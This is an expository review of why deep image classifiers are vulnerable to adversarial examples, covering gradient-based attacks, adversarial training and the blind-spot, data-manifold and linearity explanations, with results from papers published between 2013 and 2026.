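# Why deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples: blind spots, linearity and later explanations

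## What adversarial examples are and what a theory of them must explain

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model misclassify it. In the best-known cases, a neural network that labels a photograph correctly can label it an ostrich after changes to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. Two research groups described the effect independently in 2013. More than a decade of work has not eliminated it, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

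### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities, and answers with the most probable class. It therefore divides the space into regions, each with its own answer, and the decision boundary is the surface where the answer changes.

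Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's weights (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Differentiating the loss with respect to the pixels instead, with the weights held fixed, gives the input gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss.

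Now take an image x with correct label y, which the classifier f gets right. An adversarial example is an image x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is the common definition, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use essentially the same one in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. Two norms are most common: the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. Suppose an image has four pixels and the attacker shifts each by 0.03. The ℓ∞ norm is 0.03, and the ℓ2 norm is √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. Shifting a single pixel by 0.06 gives the same ℓ2 norm but doubles the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ budget therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole picture. The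 usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The definition assumes that a change within the budget leaves the true class alone. At small budgets this is mostly so, though not always.

### Finding adversarial examples, and training on them

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of a defence as well. It starts from a random point within the budget around x and computes the input gradient there. It then moves every pixel by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If a pixel has now strayed further than ε from its original value, the attack clips it back, which is the projection in the name. Then it repeats:

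xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))],

where L is the loss and Π the clipping. ("Descent" is a slightly odd word for a method that climbs the loss; it descends the loss with its sign reversed.) On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness steps and moves of 2, with seven moves during training and twenty in their hardest test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step relative of PGD and spends the whole budget in a single move.

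PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst δ, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several images. The peaks they found were far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their results support this conjecture but don't prove it, and there may still be isolated higher peaks that gradients do not lead to.

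Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, PGD runs against the network as it currently stands. The training program computes the loss on the attacked images, with their original correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next batch faces a fresh attack, because the network has changed. Written as one problem, the aim is to find weights θ that solve

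min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the defender solves the outer problem by training the network to minimize that maximum. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the perturbation budget could succeed.

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues note that this is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because nobody can search every possible δ and someone may later find a better attack.

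### Two discoveries in 2013

Attacks on simpler classifiers are older than much of the deep-learning literature suggests. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word. Researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the rate was so low because the attack was suited to linear classifiers.

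The remedy was to follow the gradient of the nonlinear classifier itself. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) did this against detectors that counted keywords in the structure of a PDF file. The attack could only raise the counts, because adding objects to a PDF is easy but deleting them tends to corrupt the file. A linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, failed almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker with no access to the detector's weights could train a substitute on 100 files, attack that, and do nearly as well. Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much harder to fool at first, because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary and the gradient there didn't show which way to change the file. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate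 ones solved this problem. The same paper shows a handwritten 3 altered until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. The attack was not meant to be invisible, since an attacker needs a malicious file to work and has no reason to care whether it looks unchanged.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a different question, namely what deep networks had learned. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's team searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer and expected it to be meaningful, such as a new background or a different shape to the object. The changes they found were almost imperceptible. Their procedure searched for the δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that produced a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They named the resulting images adversarial examples and tentatively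 suggested that these lie in rare pockets of input space that ordinary test images almost never hit.

The two starting points led to a lasting difference in method. Finding the smallest change that causes an error is the right way to measure how sensitive a network is. Biggio and Roli argue that security evaluations should instead set a limit on the size of the change and let the attacker do as much damage as possible within it. Most later experiments, including those that use PGD, follow the second approach.

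### The facts to explain

Very small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. Szegedy and colleagues did this to AlexNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness steps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary test images, but an average change of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero.

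Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues tested the same MNIST network on images with random noise of size 0.1, well above the size of the adversarial change, and it made no errors. With noise of size 0.3, its error rate was 5%. The direction of the change is therefore crucial, and a theory must explain why a few directions cause so many errors when nearly all the others are harmless, which general fragility near the training data would not explain.

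Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model often fools another, frequently with the same wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by splitting the MNIST training images into two separate halves. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half had only a weak effect on a network trained on the other half, fooling it 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. But when they stretched the same changes to size 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size stayed at 2.7%. A second network with a different layout, trained on the same half as the first, failed on 98% of the stretched examples. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the change, but it is still hard to explain if adversarial examples are accidents of one training run.

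Models without hidden layers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In the same experiments, changes of about the same size fooled the linear classifiers and the deeper networks (0.062 for the most accurate linear classifier). Keeping a linear classifier's weights very small raised this figure to 0.14, but the classifier then misclassified 20% of ordinary images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised a linear MNIST classifier's error to 99.9% with a single FGSM step at ε = 0.25. A theory that attributes adversarial examples to the nonlinearity of deep networks has to explain these linear cases separately.

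Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to adversarial examples, while training on random noise does little. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples cut a network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error between 86% and 91%. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks that could learn the ordinary task sometimes failed when trained against the stronger PGD attack, giving every image the same label. Their large CIFAR-10 network did learn, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, and fell to 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack.

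Defences have improved since then, but they only partly solve the problem. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks, and lowers a score when another attack does better. In April 2026 its top entry for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most eight brightness steps, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. An ordinary network on the same list had 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The networks at the top of the list are convolutional. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a slightly better result for a different design, the vision transformer, with 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% on unaltered images. Even these models fail on about a quarter of the test images under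 attack. Differences of a point or so at the top should be treated with some caution, because AutoAttack does not always find the worst case. One model on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to that model.

People also misclassify some of the images in the remaining quarter, because the attacks changed what the pictures appeared to show. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the source of the top entry, tested people on the 2,629 attacked images that its network got wrong. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people would have got all the other attacked images right, their average over the full test set would be 90.46%. A theory therefore has to explain the gap between about 75% and about 90%, rather than the whole gap up to 100%.

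The loss of ordinary accuracy is harder to measure. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points at this budget. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the loss was 17.47 points. The best recent robust models seem to lose much less, but they are very large and train on tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% accuracy. Explanations differ on whether the loss is inherent to the problem or results from too little data and model capacity.

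### Scope, and three explanations

Almost all of this evidence comes from image classifiers and from changes bounded by a norm. A norm is a crude measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance, even though the photograph looks the same. An explanation that works in this setting may not carry over to text, or to an attacker who can put a sticker on a road sign.

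Three explanations have shaped the debate. The blind-spot view is that the errors occur in regions with little training data, where a classifier can assign any label with almost no increase in training loss. The linearity view is that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes that push the output in the same direction add up to a large change. The non-robust features view is that networks rely on patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The main evidence for this view is that networks trained only on mislabelled adversarial images learned to classify ordinary ones.

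## The blind-spot view: errors where training data are sparse

### Rare errors close to every image

It seems odd that a network can classify nearly all new images correctly if almost every image has a misclassified neighbour. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs are extremely rare but lie near almost every test image, much as rational numbers lie among the reals. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability one, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, a test set would almost never include an adversarial input, but a search could find one near almost every test image. The researchers said they did not know how often such inputs occur.

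The comparison can't be exact, because a network's scores vary continuously with the pixels. If the network classifies an image correctly by some margin, it gives the same label to every image within a small region around it. Errors can therefore be close to the image but not arbitrarily close, and they occupy regions with some volume, the pockets in Szegedy's account. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that the errors extend over broad regions, which is evidence against pockets but doesn't settle whether errors can be both rare and close to correctly classified images.

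### Why training leaves sparse regions free

Biggio and Roli explain how such errors could survive training. The training loss is an average over the training images, so the labels a network gives to a region of input space with no training images don't affect the loss. Even one training image there would make little difference. In a set of 50,000, an extra loss of 2.3 on a single image raises the average by less than 0.00005. Biggio and Roli trace the problem to an assumption behind many learning algorithms, that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. While the assumption holds, mistakes in sparse regions do little harm because test images seldom fall there either, but an attacker breaks the assumption by choosing the input.

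This explains how a network can be both accurate and vulnerable. It also explains why adversarial training helps, since that adds labelled images where there were none. But the argument shows only that a network can mislabel images in sparse regions with little effect on its training loss. Labelling them correctly would have just as little effect, so the argument doesn't explain why the network gets them wrong. Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation also moves an image into regions with no training data, but it is almost harmless.

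The blind-spot view also has difficulty explaining why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on separate data. If the labels in a sparse region were arbitrary, the two networks should label it differently, and this transfer should be rare. A complete blind-spot theory must therefore explain how networks assign labels in regions without data.

### Distance in the network's features

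An adversarial image is very close, pixel by pixel, to an ordinary one, so "far from the training data" can't mean far in pixels. It could mean far in feature space, because two nearly identical images can have very different deep features. These features are the numbers that a network's later layers compute from an image, and the last layer uses them to produce the network's answer.

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues tested this reading on iCub, a humanoid robot that learns the names of objects from a human teacher. Its vision system passes each picture through a network already trained on ImageNet and takes 4,096 numbers from the penultimate layer. A small separate classifier then uses these numbers to name the object, and the robot can retrain this classifier for new objects with little computation. The experiment used 28 objects, including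 cups, laundry detergents and hair sprays.

As a defence, Melis and colleagues used a classifier whose score for each class falls as an input gets further from the training examples, and they rejected any input for which no class had a positive score. An adversarial image in an empty part of feature space should then be rejected.

The rejection rule worked only against small perturbations, and it reduced accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Larger perturbations gave an image deep features that were indistinguishable from those of the target class, though the picture itself was still far from looking like a different object. Training examples of the target class surrounded these images in feature space, so the images were not in a blind spot. This is partly because the attack used all of the allowed perturbation to raise the target class's score, which can move an image well past the decision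 boundary.

Melis and colleagues attribute blind-spot errors to the final classifier and say a rejection rule can fix them. When an image's features match those of another class, they attribute the error to the deep network that computes the features, and say no change to the final classifier will help. Biggio and Roli also blame an unstable representation. Images that are close together in pixels can be far apart in deep features, which violates the smoothness that learning algorithms assume. Biggio and Roli conclude that only retraining or redesigning the deeper layers would fix this.

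A defender of the blind-spot view could reply that the blind spot lies earlier in the system. The deep layers also learned from natural images alone, and their training did not determine which features to compute for an image slightly unlike any natural one.

### On and off the data manifold

That reply relies on the data manifold, the low-dimensional part of input space where natural images lie. In a collection of handwritten digits the corner pixels are always black, so a digit with one faintly grey corner pixel is off the manifold, even though nobody would notice the difference.

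Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial examples leave the manifold. They generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, rotations and changes of scale. Because they knew exactly how the images were generated, they could search for the letter image closest to each adversarial example, among all those the process could produce. The closest was almost always the original test image. The attack had therefore moved the image nearly at right angles to the manifold, since movement along it would have brought another letter image closer. A rougher test on EMNIST, a collection of real handwritten characters, gave the same result.

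In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional manifold, so the right angle between adversarial perturbations and the data manifold is less informative than it sounds. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, approximated the CIFAR-10 manifold with 128 dimensions out of 3,072. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its projection onto the manifold, so a higher ratio means a more perpendicular perturbation. The ratio was 5.6 for adversarial perturbations, against an expected 4.9 for random noise. Adversarial perturbations were slightly less perpendicular than noise on ImageNet (5.5 against 6.5) and clearly less so on MNIST (3.7 against 7).

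Adversarial perturbations differ from noise in their effect off the manifold. On CIFAR-10, the on-manifold part had roughly 18% of a perturbation's length but produced only 4% of the change in the network's scores. When Shamir and colleagues confined the attack to the manifold, it had to move CIFAR-10 images about six times as far to cause an error.

Shamir and colleagues propose the dimpled manifold model as an explanation. In this model, natural images are like a flat sheet floating in a room. The decision boundary lies almost along the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass just below the cats and just above the dogs, rather than cutting through the sheet like a wall between the cats and the dogs, as one would expect. Bending the boundary gently up and down is easier for training than threading it between clusters within the sheet, and there are no natural images off the sheet to constrain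 it. A tiny step straight down then takes a cat across the boundary. Random noise rarely does so, because it spreads over thousands of directions and puts only about 1/55 of its length into any one of them.

This explains why errors occur nearby, which the plain blind-spot argument does not, but the evidence for it is mixed. The model's proposers say that one of its three testable claims, that boundaries pass very close to the manifold, is equivalent to the known fact that nearly every image has a nearby adversarial example. They also leave transfer as the main unsolved mystery.

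Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Stutz and colleagues attacked a classifier of artificial letters by directly adjusting the letters' shift, rotation and other settings. For real images, they trained a generative model on each class. Each model compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The attack changed each number by at most 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss. The resulting misclassified images included a handwritten 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. Because the generative models only approximate the manifold, some of these images may lie slightly off it, unlike the artificial letters.

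These cases contradict any theory in which every error lies off the manifold. They are weaker evidence against the idea that sparse data cause the errors, since a training set might contain few 8s without a tail. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples are ordinary generalization errors. These examples were also much harder to find than regular adversarial examples and usually needed larger changes to the pixels. The faint, noise-like perturbations that work on nearly every image are still off the manifold and may well have a different cause.

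### Low error rates in many dimensions

Errors can be too rare for a large random test to find and still lie close to typical data points. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this with artificial data in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They drew points from two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and trained a network on 50 million of them to tell which sphere a point came from. The network made no errors on 20 million new points. But a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

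Leaving the data manifold does not cause these errors. Training data are sparse everywhere on the sphere, including where the network is right, so sparsity alone doesn't explain why it errs at some points and not others.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

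Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. An older theorem in geometry shows that errors stay furthest from the other points when they form a single cap, the piece of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly the whole sphere lies close to the equator, whichever direction one calls up. A cap with 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.10, and most points are therefore only about 0.10 away from it. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate thus little more than doubles the distance.

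A single smooth cap of errors can therefore be close to almost every point, so rare errors need not be scattered like the rational numbers. The amount of data still matters. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With 50 million training points, it learned a perfect boundary. With one million, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. These misplacements cancelled out on a typical point, but an attack could exploit them one direction at a time.

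The limit is much looser for real images than for spheres. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images and lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a distance of only 1.3. Adversarial training raised the distance to about 5.0 in Mądry and colleagues' network, although its error rate was higher, at 1.4%. MNIST classifiers are therefore more fragile than the geometry of the data requires.

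Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the geometric account on larger images. They shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks. Theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that each class spreads smoothly over the input space. The image classes were so tightly confined that one such theorem gave a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because a probability is never below zero.

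Measured per pixel, attacks still became easier as the images grew. For the most robust networks, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool them on 90% of images fell by a factor of about six for food images and more than twenty for AI-generated ones. The ℓ2 norm of the whole change grew somewhat, however, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the structure of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

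### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues study the shape of the regions that a network assigns to each class, rather than the shape of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of "cat". They clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 and stop once the probability passes 0.9.

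They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio,

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where the λⱼ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and 3,072 if CIFAR-10 images vary equally in every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy it was about 3,060. For natural images of a single class it was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the "cat" region fills so much of input space that every picture of a dog or an airplane lies close to it.

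Across 18 networks, those whose perceptual manifolds had lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy, and their manifolds lay farther from random noise. The manifolds of the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. Samples from nearly all the manifolds looked like noise, but in the most robust networks a few of the lowest-dimensional classes produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. The relationship between dimension and robust accuracy is loose in places. One network reached 43% robust accuracy even though its manifolds had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions, depending on the class.

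Salvatore and colleagues analysed how distance depends on dimension in a toy model where the manifold is an ellipsoid. As the manifold's dimension rises to the full 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. However, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3. The toy model therefore shows the right trend but does not by itself show that the manifold is within an attacker's reach.

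It is also doubtful whether the measured dimension is independent of the distance it is meant to explain, because both come from the same sampling runs. If the manifold is close to the starting point, the run is short and the resulting sample is still almost entirely noise. Uniform noise varies equally in all directions, so a million samples of it, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost exactly the figure for the ordinary network. The samples from ordinary networks also have a flat frequency spectrum and nearly equal variance in every direction, as noise does. When Salvatore and colleagues ran a similar test on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of random letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

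A longer run lets the network's gradients add more structure to the noise, which lowers the participation ratio. Robust networks tend to need longer runs because small changes to the input have little effect on their outputs. Dimension, distance and robust accuracy could therefore be correlated even if dimension had no effect on robustness. Strictly speaking, the dimension is also the same for every network. The probability varies continuously with the pixels, so any non-empty region where it exceeds 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio measures only how widely the samples spread within that region.

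Salvatore and colleagues repeated the runs starting from natural images. The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and strongly correlated with them, which supports using noise to compare how far networks are from an error, but these runs don't provide a separate measurement of dimension. For an ordinary network, short runs from natural images would presumably end at points that vary about as little as natural images do, so the estimated dimension would be closer to 10 than to 3,060. A fairer test would estimate the dimension from several kinds of starting image and check whether it still predicts robust accuracy among networks with similar distances.

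## The linearity view: many small changes that add up

### A linear score

Even a linear classifier can have adversarial examples. For two classes, it multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and answers according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to move every pixel by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote this as

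η = ε sign(w), which gives w·η = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, m is their mean size and n is the number of pixels. Extra pixels increase the shift in the score but leave the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation at ε. Many changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large one.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose that every weight has size 0.05 and that ε is 0.25. Each pixel then moves the score by only 0.0125, but if all the changes push the score in the same direction, together they move it by 9.8. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and a typical shift is 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, so the adversarial perturbation moves the score 28 times as far as noise of the same size. In logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, a shift of 9.8 can raise the probability of a class from under 1% to over 99%.

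By the same arithmetic, random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, which is why training on it gives so little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the formula on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

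### Deep networks

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough. Many consist of units that are linear over wide ranges, because such units are easier to train. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. If the loss is roughly linear around an image, the input gradient can take the place of w:

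η = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

This is FGSM, which needs only one gradient computation. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The linear softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum per digit, was wrong more often (99.9%) but less confident (79.3%). On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.1, measured on pixels that the researchers had rescaled.

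These results support the linearity view but don't prove it, because the gradient of a curved function also points uphill. The evidence is firmer for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) considers inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values. With high probability, the network's output and its gradient are both about 1 in size, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √d, so one step of roughly constant length is enough to flip the sign of the output. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the step is about 2% of the input's length, up to a constant factor. For ReLU networks, a single direction works for most inputs, which fits the finding that "universal" perturbations can fool a network on many images.

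*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended the result to deeper networks and removed the limit on their width. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved a similar theorem for convolutional networks of fixed depth with smooth units, so it does not cover ReLU.

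These theorems assume random weights, which a network has only before training, so they don't show that networks are still vulnerable after training. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem about trained two-layer networks, but it applies only when there are no more than about √d training examples, which is about 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.

The small effects that add up may come from interference between features as well as from separate pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another.

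### Broad regions and shared errors

If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact end point, errors should continue as the perturbation grows. Goodfellow and colleagues took a handwritten 4 and varied the perturbation size ε along the FGSM direction. The maxout network's ten class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and its wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. This is evidence against the view that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, but it covers only one line through input space.

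Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, explored many more directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for about 50 directions. They also sampled random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with few large jumps. The measurements exclude mixtures that reached the boundary only outside the valid range of pixel values, which made up as many as 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network.

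These results contradict the pockets conjecture, but they don't fit a perfectly flat boundary either. The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at right angles, so moving perpendicular to that route never reaches the boundary. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so flat boundaries between an image's class and the other nine could account for at most nine perpendicular directions. An inexact search might find a few more, but finding 50 strongly suggests that the boundary curves. Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature directly and found more in the adversarial directions than in random ones.

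The linearity view also offers an explanation of transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that different networks all resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. That classifier has similar weights whichever sample of the data it learns from, so the same perturbation should fool all the networks. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler classifiers, a linear softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an input by its distance from a central pattern for each class. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time.

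The gap between the two supports the hypothesis, but 54.3% is high for the RBF network, which is supposed to be nonlinear. If the nine wrong labels were equally likely, chance agreement would be about 11%. The RBF network agreed with the linear softmax classifier about as often, 53.6% of the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues infer that it is partly linear too. The agreement may also occur because some digits look alike, so any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. The researchers say their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

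Averaging over twelve maxout networks, trained from different random starting points, did not remove the shared errors. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of examples made to fool the whole ensemble and 87.9% of examples made to fool just one member.

### Confident errors far from the data

Linear extrapolation could explain how a network labels inputs in regions without training data, which the blind-spot view does not explain. A linear classifier's score keeps growing as an input moves in the direction of the weights, so the classifier can become more confident as the input gets further from the training data.

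Goodfellow and colleagues gave MNIST classifiers 10,000 images of noise, drawing every pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They counted it as an error if a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The linear softmax classifier made it on 59.8%, and the RBF network never did. The labels were far from arbitrary, since 45.3% of the maxout network's errors were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8.

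The two views are therefore partly compatible. Where data is lacking, the network could give any label, and its nearly linear response determines which one it gives. The noise experiment is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples, because the noise images are much further from the data than adversarial examples are. Their typical length is 28, whereas changing every pixel of a digit by 0.25 moves it a distance of 7.

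Adding data to the empty region helped only a little. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to reject all the noise images without reducing its accuracy on ordinary digits, but changing a noise image by a single gradient step could still fool it.

### Dimension and the tilt of the boundary

Whether a label changes depends on how far the score can move and also on how far it was from the threshold t to begin with. For a linear classifier, the smallest ℓ∞ budget that brings an image to the boundary is

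ε* = |w·x − t| / ‖w‖₁.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the top of this fraction can grow with the number of pixels as fast as the bottom. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side by interpolation and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

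More pixels alone, then, do not make a linear classifier more vulnerable. But interpolated pixels mostly repeat what the original pixels showed, so the score of a typical digit grows in proportion to n. If the pixels and weights are unrelated, as in a network with random weights, a typical score grows only with √n, and an attacker can succeed with a smaller change to each pixel as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested images at four sizes and also found that larger images were easier to attack, per pixel.

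Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They trained a support vector machine on images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. It learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would then also be unsure of the class. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples.

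They add that the linear classifiers Goodfellow's team attacked on MNIST are a poor model of deep networks. The perturbations that fooled those classifiers were plainly visible and looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are faint and look like noise.

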